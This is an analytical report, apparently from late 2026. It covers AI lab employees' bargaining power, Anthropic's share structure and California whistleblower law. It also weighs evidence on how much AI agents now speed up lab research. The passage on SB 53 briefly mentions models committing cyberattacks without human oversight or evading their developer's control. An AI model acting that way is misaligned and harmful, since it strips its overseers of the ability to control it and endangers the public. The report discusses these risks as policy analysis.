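On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Unlike OpenAI's staff in 2023, they addressed the government and did not threaten to leave.

Lab leaders could agree with these researchers without giving up much. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies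 were trying to write rules to suit themselves.

The letter came before these statements, but so did a series of serious security incidents at the labs, which would have given executives reason to speak up anyway. The labs have changed what they do less than what they say. Anthropic's IPO filing, as Mowshowitz reads it, commits the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, but to taking the other steps only if the whole industry does. That position fits the letter, whose signatories wanted governments to coordinate the labs. It also means the staff's main request depends on politicians, who would lose much less than Anthropic if its researchers resigned.

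The 1,100 signatories were also few relative to the labs' workforces. Even if all of them had worked at Anthropic, they would have made up only about a fifth of its staff. By comparison, more than nine in ten OpenAI employees signed the 2023 letter to the company's board.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, and left the industry. He had joined Anthropic earlier that year because of its reputation for safety. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were both "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). He told the *Wall Street Journal* that Anthropic's safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept advancing.

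Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings, including Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic and resigned in February. This time, several colleagues still at the company publicly supported Coxon. The day after Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), wrote that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, though he considered the risk from current models low.

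Coxon's complaint was about a race between companies, so Anthropic could not have fully addressed it alone. The company had not responded publicly by the following day. Seven weeks later, it warned investors in its IPO filing of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". State of AI had pointed out that if the company played down the danger, one of its own senior researchers would be on record contradicting it. But such filings list even remote risks, and Mowshowitz thought this one still played down the danger a good deal.

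Hirschman's book helps explain why resigning on principle is a hard choice. A researcher who leaves a lab because its models might be dangerous is still exposed to any danger they pose, unlike a passenger who stops using a bad railway. Leaving also means giving up the chance to argue from inside, and Hirschman thought people in this position often stay too long for that reason. His example was the officials who privately doubted the Vietnam War but remained in President Johnson's government. Their colleagues came to treat them as official dissenters, whose objections everyone could predict and therefore discount.

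Labs could treat safety researchers the same way. Hubinger kept his job at Anthropic after saying publicly that the company had no plan for its most serious problem. Anthropic may be unusually tolerant, or it may have concluded that such statements do not threaten its business. Coxon could attract attention by leaving, but only once. Hubinger can still resign, and this implied threat weakens each time he objects and stays.

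### Dismissals and shares

Labs can also remove people who object. On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. It said they had broken the "deep level of trust" needed to keep its systems safe. Curi, writing the next day, took the dismissals as a sign that the company would tolerate only limited dissent. OpenAI did not cite the employees' beliefs as a reason, and labs do need to keep some information secret. But anyone who wants to prove that a lab is unsafe will probably need evidence the lab considers confidential.

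An earlier case shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge such a dispute. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner said he had shared a document with outside researchers for comment and that it contained nothing sensitive. He also said OpenAI had earlier reprimanded him for sending the board a memo about the company's poor security, and had cited that memo when it dismissed him. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal.

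A large lab loses little by dismissing three people unless many of their colleagues resign in protest. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government, and it kept the contract. The protesters came from across the company, and most were much easier to replace than a frontier researcher.

Employees' shares also limit what they will do. An Anthropic employee with the average holding, worth $43.9 million at the IPO price, loses about $2.2 million if the share price falls by 5 percent, so a public warning that frightens investors is expensive even for an employee who keeps their job. In 2023, OpenAI's staff had a financial interest in their demand for Altman's return, because it would save the tender offer. Most demands for slower or safer development would cost employees money, and these demands have attracted far less support.

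A stock-market listing could make staff more willing to object, because someone who has sold $20 million of shares can afford to resign on principle. But the people who care most may be the first to resign. If they all leave within a few months of being able to sell, the remaining staff will lose their strongest allies, much as the Nigerian railway lost its most demanding customers.

Researchers in China have fewer ways to object together. Independent trade unions are illegal there, and public criticism of a company can become a political matter. The best-known protest by Chinese programmers, the 996.ICU campaign of 2019, opposed working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week. The organisers ran it anonymously on GitHub, an American site for sharing code. Chinese researchers change employers often enough to have leverage over their pay, but they have not publicly used that leverage to influence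 safety or government policy on anything like the scale in the United States.

### Votes for Anthropic's founders and employees

Anthropic has written some of its dependence on particular people into its voting rules. Its stock has five classes:

| Class | Holder | Voting power | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other shareholders | 49.9 percent of the general vote, divided among all the shares | Yes |
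| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the general vote elects the other three directors, so the founders can choose those three but not the whole board. The trust's share also has no expiry date. Existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, and each serves a one-year term that the trust can renew indefinitely.

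The founders vote their special share as a group. Any four of the seven can decide how to use it (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If there is no majority, the share follows the split among Class A shareholders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member of the group.

A founder who quits, dies, sells too many shares or is removed for misconduct can lose their place in the group that holds this power, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a repost of a Reuters report. The group keeps its special vote as long as at least three founders remain. Its decisions need a majority, so if only three remained, two people could control 50.1 percent of the vote. After the special vote ends, Class A shareholders elect the three directors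 the founders used to choose, and the trust still elects the other four.

This arrangement gives the founders an unusual reason to stay. Most shareholders keep their votes when they leave a company, so a founder with ordinary shares could retire and still outvote everyone else. An Anthropic founder loses the vote by quitting, but can keep it after giving away nearly all of their shares. Investors therefore rely on the same people to run and control the company, and several departures would affect both its management and who controls it.

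Class E shares give Anthropic's employees a formal vote, but only on certain matters, which *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes as "specified protections". Staff cannot use the shares to choose ordinary directors, set strategy or stop a model's release.

The vote may matter most in a dispute with the trust. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. If the trust's four directors dismissed Amodei and most of the company wanted him back, the founders and employees would have a legal way to oppose the trust before the company came close to collapse. OpenAI's staff could respond to a similar decision in 2023 only by threatening to leave.

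This also gives employees a check on the founders, who need their support. The strength of that check depends on the size of the majority required and on whether employees feel free to vote against the people who run the company. If the trust tried to delay a profitable model for safety reasons, the people voting on whether to overrule it could each have millions of dollars at stake, unlike the trustees.

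Before the listing, investors had a similar power. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. But *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) examined the company's charter in October 2026 and found no way for other shareholders to override the trust. It concluded that any such rule must be in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time.

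Anthropic's rules are clearer about who chooses the directors than about who decides whether to release a dangerous model. The trust has no authority over daily management. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to leave release decisions to the board. In practice, executives will rely heavily on the employees who test the model, and their influence will depend on whether they can report bad results without losing their jobs.

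### Whistleblower protection in California

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they mainly cover illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. They asked companies to create an anonymous way to report concerns to directors, regulators and independent experts. They also wanted the right to go public if no adequate process existed.

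California met part of this request with SB 53, a law that took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Those employees can also report violations of SB 53 itself. Companies may not use contracts or internal policies to prevent these reports.

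The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve particular kinds of harm, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. An employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists but does not have to prove it.

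Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates and inform officers and directors of reports at least quarterly. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and, if successful, recover legal fees. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

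SB 53's whistleblower protection has two large gaps. First, it covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A pretraining engineer who finds a dangerous result may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the authorities. Second, SB 53 covers only reports made to the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's managers, or colleagues with the power to investigate or fix the problem. It does not protect a researcher who gives the same evidence to a journalist or posts it online.

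British law is broader in both respects. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 covers workers in almost any job, including many agency staff, and can protect disclosures to the press if they meet strict conditions. For example, the worker must not be acting for personal gain and must usually have tried to report the problem elsewhere first. A Google DeepMind researcher who speaks to a newspaper may therefore be safer in London than in California.

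Neither law lets an employee stop a training run or a release. But the right to report a danger, unlike a threat to resign, does not weaken when a lab can easily replace the employee.

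## How much of the labs' research work has AI taken over?

Researchers can bargain with a lab only while it needs their work, and AI models now do a good deal of that work. Nolan reports that Anthropic's IPO filing warns investors about the company's reliance on its own models for research and says that they write "a large and growing share of our code". Mowshowitz reads the filing as making such automation the core of the business plan. Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it can "close the loop" by having its models build their own successors.

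As of December 2026, no lab has fully automated its research. AI writes most of the code at the leading labs, runs many experiments and can design some of them. People still choose most of the research questions and decide what to do with the results.

### From choosing a question to deciding what comes next

A research project has roughly six steps. Someone chooses a question, designs an experiment, writes the code, runs it, interprets the results and decides what to do next.

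People still make most of the decisions. OpenAI's finding that its agents produce very little high-level planning fits this, but the measure is flawed because a decision to drop a project takes one sentence, while the code for it can run to thousands of lines. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, 2026) describes a similar division of labour, in which engineers can hand Claude a loosely specified problem and people supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. According to a summary of that report by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, *即将IPO的大模型巨头，劝你暂停AI研究* (2026), people also still judge whether to trust a result and when to abandon a dead end.

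In at least one Anthropic project, on AI safety, agents running on Claude proposed the hypotheses, designed the experiments and ran them all. The aim was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's guidance, and the score was the share of the performance gap between the two models that the training closed. The agents closed 97 percent of the gap, according to 智东西, while two human researchers closed 23 percent in a week. A project with a single numerical score suits agents because they can try many ideas and keep whichever scores highest. When Anthropic tried the agents' best method on one of its production models, it found no statistically significant improvement.

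AI has taken over coding more completely than any other step. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from single digits before February 2025. By late October the figure was 90 percent, according to 雷峰网's *别再盯着 800 亿美元亏损了，Anthropic 的 AI 造 AI 已推进到 26%！*. Quality has also improved. On a fixed test of making a program run faster, Claude's best speed-up rose from about threefold to 52-fold within a year.

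Agents also run a growing share of experiments. In January 2026 researchers at OpenAI used them mainly to write research and infrastructure code. OpenAI says that by August the agents were doing more of every kind of work, especially technical help and monitoring training runs. Each active experimenter was also running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. But OpenAI also had much more compute by then, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents.

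There is less evidence on how well AI interprets results. CORE-Bench, a test cited by Favaro and Clark, gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the findings. Models succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and nearly always fifteen months later. But the right answers are already known, so the test doesn't measure how well a model can judge whether a surprising result in a new experiment is a discovery or a bug, as researchers have to do.

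Anthropic took records of real research and compared the next step a model would have taken with the one the researcher took. According to 智东西, the model's choice was better in 64 percent of cases. This is the most direct evidence that AI is acquiring research taste, but the researchers had already decided what was worth studying, which is harder than choosing the next step within a project.

In September Anthropic published a figure for all its research and development. *Anthropic says its chatbot Claude is taking over the work* (Waldvogel, 2026) reported that Claude could "lead" about 26 percent of the tasks in an internal review, up from zero in February, with people only supervising and giving high-level direction. Anthropic added that Claude never worked fully autonomously. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cited an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd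 in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes the remaining tasks are no harder to automate than those Claude can already lead, but agents probably took over the easiest tasks first.

One project shows how much a single person can now delegate to AI. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) describes how dozens of agents, under one researcher, took 11 days to write the first complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematicians had known a proof since the 1990s, so the agents had a fixed goal, and Lean could check a step within minutes. By contrast, a new training method may need weeks on thousands of chips before anyone knows whether it works, and the result can still be ambiguous.

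### OpenAI's deadlines for automated research

In October 2025 Sam Altman set OpenAI the goals of building an automated research intern by September 2026 and a more capable automated researcher by March 2028. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had met the first goal. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

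The definition's phrase "under human direction" leaves room for a lot of human help. In the six months before the announcement, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Tasks lasting several days presumably needed more help. Human interns need help too, but a manager could not leave such a system alone for a week. OpenAI also chose the definition and the test.

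Independent tests make the claim plausible. Favaro and Clark cite measurements of the longest software tasks that models can reliably complete, based on how long a person would need. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12 hours. The length used to double every seven months, but more recently it has doubled about every four. At that pace, it would reach 24 hours, or three working days, in another four months.

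OpenAI also calculated that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Until June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. This ratio counts running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a bug adds a full workday whether or not it fixes the bug. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents and doesn't show how many researchers they could replace.

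### Why share of code is a poor measure of speed

Suppose a project takes 20 working days, of which a researcher spends eight writing code, six waiting for training runs and six thinking and reading results. If agents wrote all the code instantly, the project would still take 12 days. AI's share of the code would be 100 percent, but research would be only 1.67 times as fast. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, the whole becomes

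1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast.

With 40 percent of the time spent on coding and a tenfold speed-up, the result is 1 / (0.6 + 0.04), or about 1.56.

The share of code also leaves out the time people spend telling agents what to write and checking the result. Some AI-written code is not good enough to use. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reported in a March 2026 note that maintainers of open-source projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests.

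The amount of code each person produces is more informative, because people who gained nothing from extra code would have little reason to produce it. In the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day as they had before coding agents. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used this figure to estimate how much more research each person was doing. In the simplest version of the model, a researcher's output rises by

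*U* = *M*^*β*,

where *M* is the increase in code and *β* is the share of time that researchers used to spend coding. With *M* = 8 and *β* = 0.5, *U* is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

Kwa also varied the assumption about how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as thinking and writing. The answer stayed between 2.75 and 3.07 across a wide range of assumptions. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will have spent less time coding, so agents must have made coding much faster for output to still rise eightfold. If it is a good substitute, researchers will have spent more time coding, and a smaller speedup explains the same increase.

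The eightfold figure may exaggerate, however. In an earlier METR study, ten developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code has become that much wordier, Kwa's estimate drops to around 2. Agents also make it easy to write things that nobody would have bothered with before. People at METR, for example, have diagrammed all the dependencies between a project's tasks and redone a project's entire statistical analysis for one sanity check. Kwa settled on a central estimate of about 2.5, and noted that some colleagues disagree.

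Even if each researcher gets 2.5 times as much done, the lab's research speeds up by less, because experiments also need compute. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research:

speed of research = (labour)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45.

Under this rule, 2.5 times as much labour makes research about 1.66 times as fast if compute is unchanged. To double the speed of research through labour alone, each researcher would have to become about 3.5 times as productive. Much of the benefit of automation would therefore be lost because researchers would have to wait for chips.

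### METR's trials with software developers

Developers are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In 2025 METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 real tasks on projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly allowed or barred the use of AI. The developers took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

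That result describes the tools of early 2025, which could not yet work for hours unattended. METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that developers from the first trial now took about 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits about 4 percent less, though in both groups the margin of error included no effect. METR (2026) thought its result probably understated the speedup, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back the tasks on which they expected it to help most. METR had also cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made them less willing to do tedious work without AI.

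Researchers who can't run a clean experiment have to rely on surveys. METR's May 2026 survey asked people separately how much faster AI made their tasks and how much more valuable it made their work. The two can differ, because someone who uses AI to finish ten trivial jobs gains a lot of speed but little value. Kwa reports that METR's respondents put their gain at around twofold, while the median answer in Anthropic's March staff survey was fourfold. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR found that the company's survey was weak evidence because of its small sample, broad questions and framing.

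### Estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic

METR has since spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic with a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

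The main public evidence is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on it 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the earlier figures for Anthropic's models may have been too low, or that the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If the earlier figures were too low, some of the acceleration is measurement error.

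METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If progress has doubled in speed, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that other factors had helped in late 2025. There is a precedent for such factors, since Epoch AI found that an earlier acceleration in AI capabilities coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, when agents did little of the labs' research.

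AI agents working entirely on their own had not yet made any highly significant contribution to the most important parts of training, though researchers described early signs that they soon might. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR took no payment, but it depends on labs for access, and one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

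Anthropic's estimates rose during the year. In April it said that AI had fallen "well short" of doubling its pace of progress and had mostly sped up engineering rather than research judgement. In August it said publicly that the speed-up was significant but below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reported that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the August report, where it considered a factor of more than two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators.

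The main estimates from 2026 measure different things:

| Date | Source | What it measures | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Overall progress, due to AI | Well short of 2 |
| July | Kwa | Output per researcher, from coding agents alone | About 2.5 |
| August | Anthropic's public report | Research, due to AI | Less than 2 |
| September | Anthropic, cited by Mowshowitz | Overall progress | At least 1.5 |
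| November | METR | Improvement in models, from all causes | About 2 |

The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it already had. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

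These estimates are closer than they look. Kwa's figure of 2.5 per researcher becomes 1.66 for research as a whole under Greenblatt's rule, close to the 1.8 implied by METR's guess. But both estimates depend heavily on judgement, and both concern Anthropic. OpenAI has published detailed data on how its researchers use agents, but its September account gave no estimate of the overall speed-up and warned that progress would probably not keep pace with the growth in code and experiments.

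### OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI has published a different kind of evidence, the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. For each piece of text, or token, the tester notes the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, so a lower number is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the figures in November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and proposed that labs use them to agree on limits. (Perplexity is another way of expressing loss.)

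*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Assuming natural logarithms, the probability that the models gave to the right token rose by about 2 percent a year in the first period and about 17 percent a year in the second. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to compute, would have predicted a slowdown.

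The ratio of seven is large partly because earlier progress was slow. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 barely improved on GPT-4 by this measure, although it came out almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in that period came mostly from reinforcement learning and reasoning. If loss had fallen twice as fast in those years, the same recent improvement would have given a ratio of about 3.5.

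A LessWrong contributor argued in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that the drop can be explained without AI assistance. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems and applied the ideas people had accumulated in the meantime, using compute that was already available.

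The timing supports gw's view of the start of the acceleration. Loss began to fall faster in February, but at the beginning of the year the median researcher at OpenAI made only modest use of coding agents, and agents didn't work more total hours than people until the summer. They can't have done much of the research behind a model that finished training in the winter. They could have contributed much more to later models, including GPT-6.2, but the loss curve alone doesn't show how much of the improvement came from agents rather than from better data, more compute or ideas that people had years ago. Working that out would require OpenAI to reveal which changes lowered the loss and who or what found each of them.

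Some of the drop might also be measurement error. The test sample is small, and GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4, which affects the average. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the shape of the curve.

Loss also doesn't reflect anything that happens after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and its successor o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Most of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) made the same objection in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* when he published Anthropic's loss curve in December. A lab's agents could therefore transform its reinforcement learning without affecting this measure. Pachocki expects AI to contribute to a burst of advances in pretraining methods as early as 2027.

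### Hiring and team sizes

The labs have so far added agents without reducing their staff. Anthropic's workforce grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, while the share of its code written by Claude rose from single digits to about 90 percent. That growth includes non-research staff, so it is weak evidence about demand for researchers.

In January 2026 Altman told developers that OpenAI planned to slow its hiring sharply, because it expected to do more with fewer people and didn't want to hire aggressively and then have to lay people off. Two months later, however, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of the year. A company with fast-growing revenue can need more staff even if each employee gets more done.

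Automation seems to be changing the size of teams before the size of companies. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in January that one very talented person at Meta could now complete projects that used to need a big team. At OpenAI, a growing number of researchers run four or more agents at once. Anthropic's shift towards senior technical hires fits this pattern, since a person who directs agents has to know what to ask for and recognise when the result is wrong. In one scenario in Anthropic's June report, a company of a hundred people does the work of a hundred thousand.

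For now, labs are spending heavily to equip the researchers they have. By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that is more than $150,000 a year for the median researcher and more than $1.75 million for each of the heaviest users. OpenAI's actual cost is lower because it doesn't pay retail prices, but at those prices the heaviest users' agents cost more than the average Anthropic employee.

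## Does automation make researchers less valuable or more?

Frontier labs have kept hiring while agents took over most of their coding. That makes sense for now, because a researcher who directs agents gets more done and is worth more to the lab. But if each researcher gets ten times as much done, the lab may eventually run out of work for some of its researchers.

### A model of research tasks

Suppose that testing one idea takes a person a year and involves many tasks, all of them necessary. AI does a share *a* of the tasks, instantly and for free, and people do the rest. Each idea then needs only 1 − *a* years of human work, so *H* people can test

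*H* / (1 − *a*)

ideas a year. This is Amdahl's law applied to a whole workforce, with the automated tasks taking no time. Output per person doubles when AI does 50 percent of the tasks and rises tenfold at 90 percent. The last tasks matter most. Automating the first half adds one idea per person per year, while going from 90 to 95 percent adds ten. At 100 percent the formula breaks down, because the lab no longer needs people.

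Until then, automation makes each person more valuable, but only if the lab has enough compute to test everything its staff can prepare. At 90 percent automation, a lab with enough compute loses ten ideas a year instead of one when someone resigns.

Suppose a lab has 1,000 staff and enough compute to test 5,000 ideas a year. The staff reach that limit when 1,000 / (1 − *a*) = 5,000, which happens at *a* = 80 percent. Beyond that point the lab needs only 5,000 × (1 − *a*) people:

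| Share of tasks AI does | Ideas 1,000 people could prepare | Ideas the lab can test | People it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 50 percent | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 80 percent | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| 90 percent | 10,000 | 5,000 | 500 |
| 98 percent | 50,000 | 5,000 | 100 |
| 100 percent | No limit | 5,000 | 0 |

An extra researcher abruptly stops adding value once the lab's chips are fully used. One more person adds nearly five ideas a year at 79 percent automation, but none at 81 percent. At 90 percent, the lab still needs 500 people, but 1,000 know how to do those jobs. Pay will fall as they compete, unless the remaining tasks need skills that few of them have.

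Choosing experiments is probably one of those tasks. Once compute limits how many experiments a lab can run, the lab can make faster progress only by testing better ideas. Raising the success rate from 10 to 12 percent produces 20 more successes a year in a lab that tests 1,000 ideas and 100 more in a lab that tests 5,000, so the same improvement in research taste is worth five times as much at the limit. A lab could cut its staff from 1,000 to 100 and still have good reason to raise the pay of the people who choose its experiments.

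A lab can also raise the limit by getting more compute. To keep all 500 people busy as AI's share goes from 90 to 95 percent, it has to double its compute, which is plausible given that Anthropic's compute bill nearly quadrupled in a year. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more compute, because they need it to find out which ideas work. After allowing for this, Tadepalli attributes less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, compared with METR's 80 percent.

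The model assumes that AI's share of the tasks rises to 100 percent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) has a more gradual version, in which each 1 percent improvement in technology removes a fixed percentage, μ, of the tasks that only people can do. If μ is 1, a tenfold improvement in technology cuts those tasks from 10 percent of the work to 1 percent, and another tenfold improvement cuts them to 0.1 percent, but they never disappear completely. The paper leaves out the compute that experiments need, so it can't show whether a lab would run short of chips first.

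Real agents also run on chips that the lab could use for experiments, which lowers the limit. But the limit can't be as sharp as it is in the model, because labs keep hiring even though their researchers already have more ideas than chips to test them. Presumably extra people still help by designing experiments that use less compute or by picking better ones.

### Can labs substitute compute for researchers?

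The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily a lab can substitute compute for people, or people for compute. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, σ is the percentage by which the lab's compute per employee rises.

When σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and a lab spends a growing share of its budget on whichever becomes cheaper. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a growing share goes to whichever becomes more expensive, because the lab can't do without it. At exactly 1, the shares stay constant, as in Greenblatt's rule of thumb, which multiplies labour^0.55 by compute^0.45.

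Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* from 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their baseline estimate is 2.58. At that value, a 10 percent rise in wages relative to the price of compute would lead a lab to use about 28 percent more compute per employee. Their alternative estimate is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

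The two estimates differ because they measure compute differently. The baseline counts calculations, which became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade. Labs spent a growing share of their money on them, as they would if compute could replace people. The alternative counts experiments close to the size of the largest models, which grew so fast that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. If a calculation costs half as much but an experiment needs 20 times as many, the experiment costs ten times as much. By this measure, labs spent a growing share of their money on something that was getting more expensive relative to wages, which suggests that they couldn't replace it with more people.

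The data don't show which way of counting is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, that every lab used a third as much compute for research as for training. This implies that the number of frontier-size experiments a lab could run never changed. When they calculated compute prices differently, the baseline estimate fell to 0.89, slightly on the side of complements. They also treated all labour as equally skilled, so even a correct estimate would not show whether compute can replace the few people who choose the experiments.

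The answer depends largely on how well small experiments predict large ones. If a lab could learn what it needed from experiments a thousandth of the size of its largest training run, it could run a thousand of them with the compute used for that run. But some methods show most of their benefit only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a model design that is 1.1 times as efficient as the standard one in a small training run and four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. A lab that relied on the small test might drop the design. Davidson guesses that the way companies measure progress makes this only a small obstacle to automated research. A researcher who could recognise such a method early would save the lab a lot of compute, so good research taste can partly make up for a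 shortage of chips.

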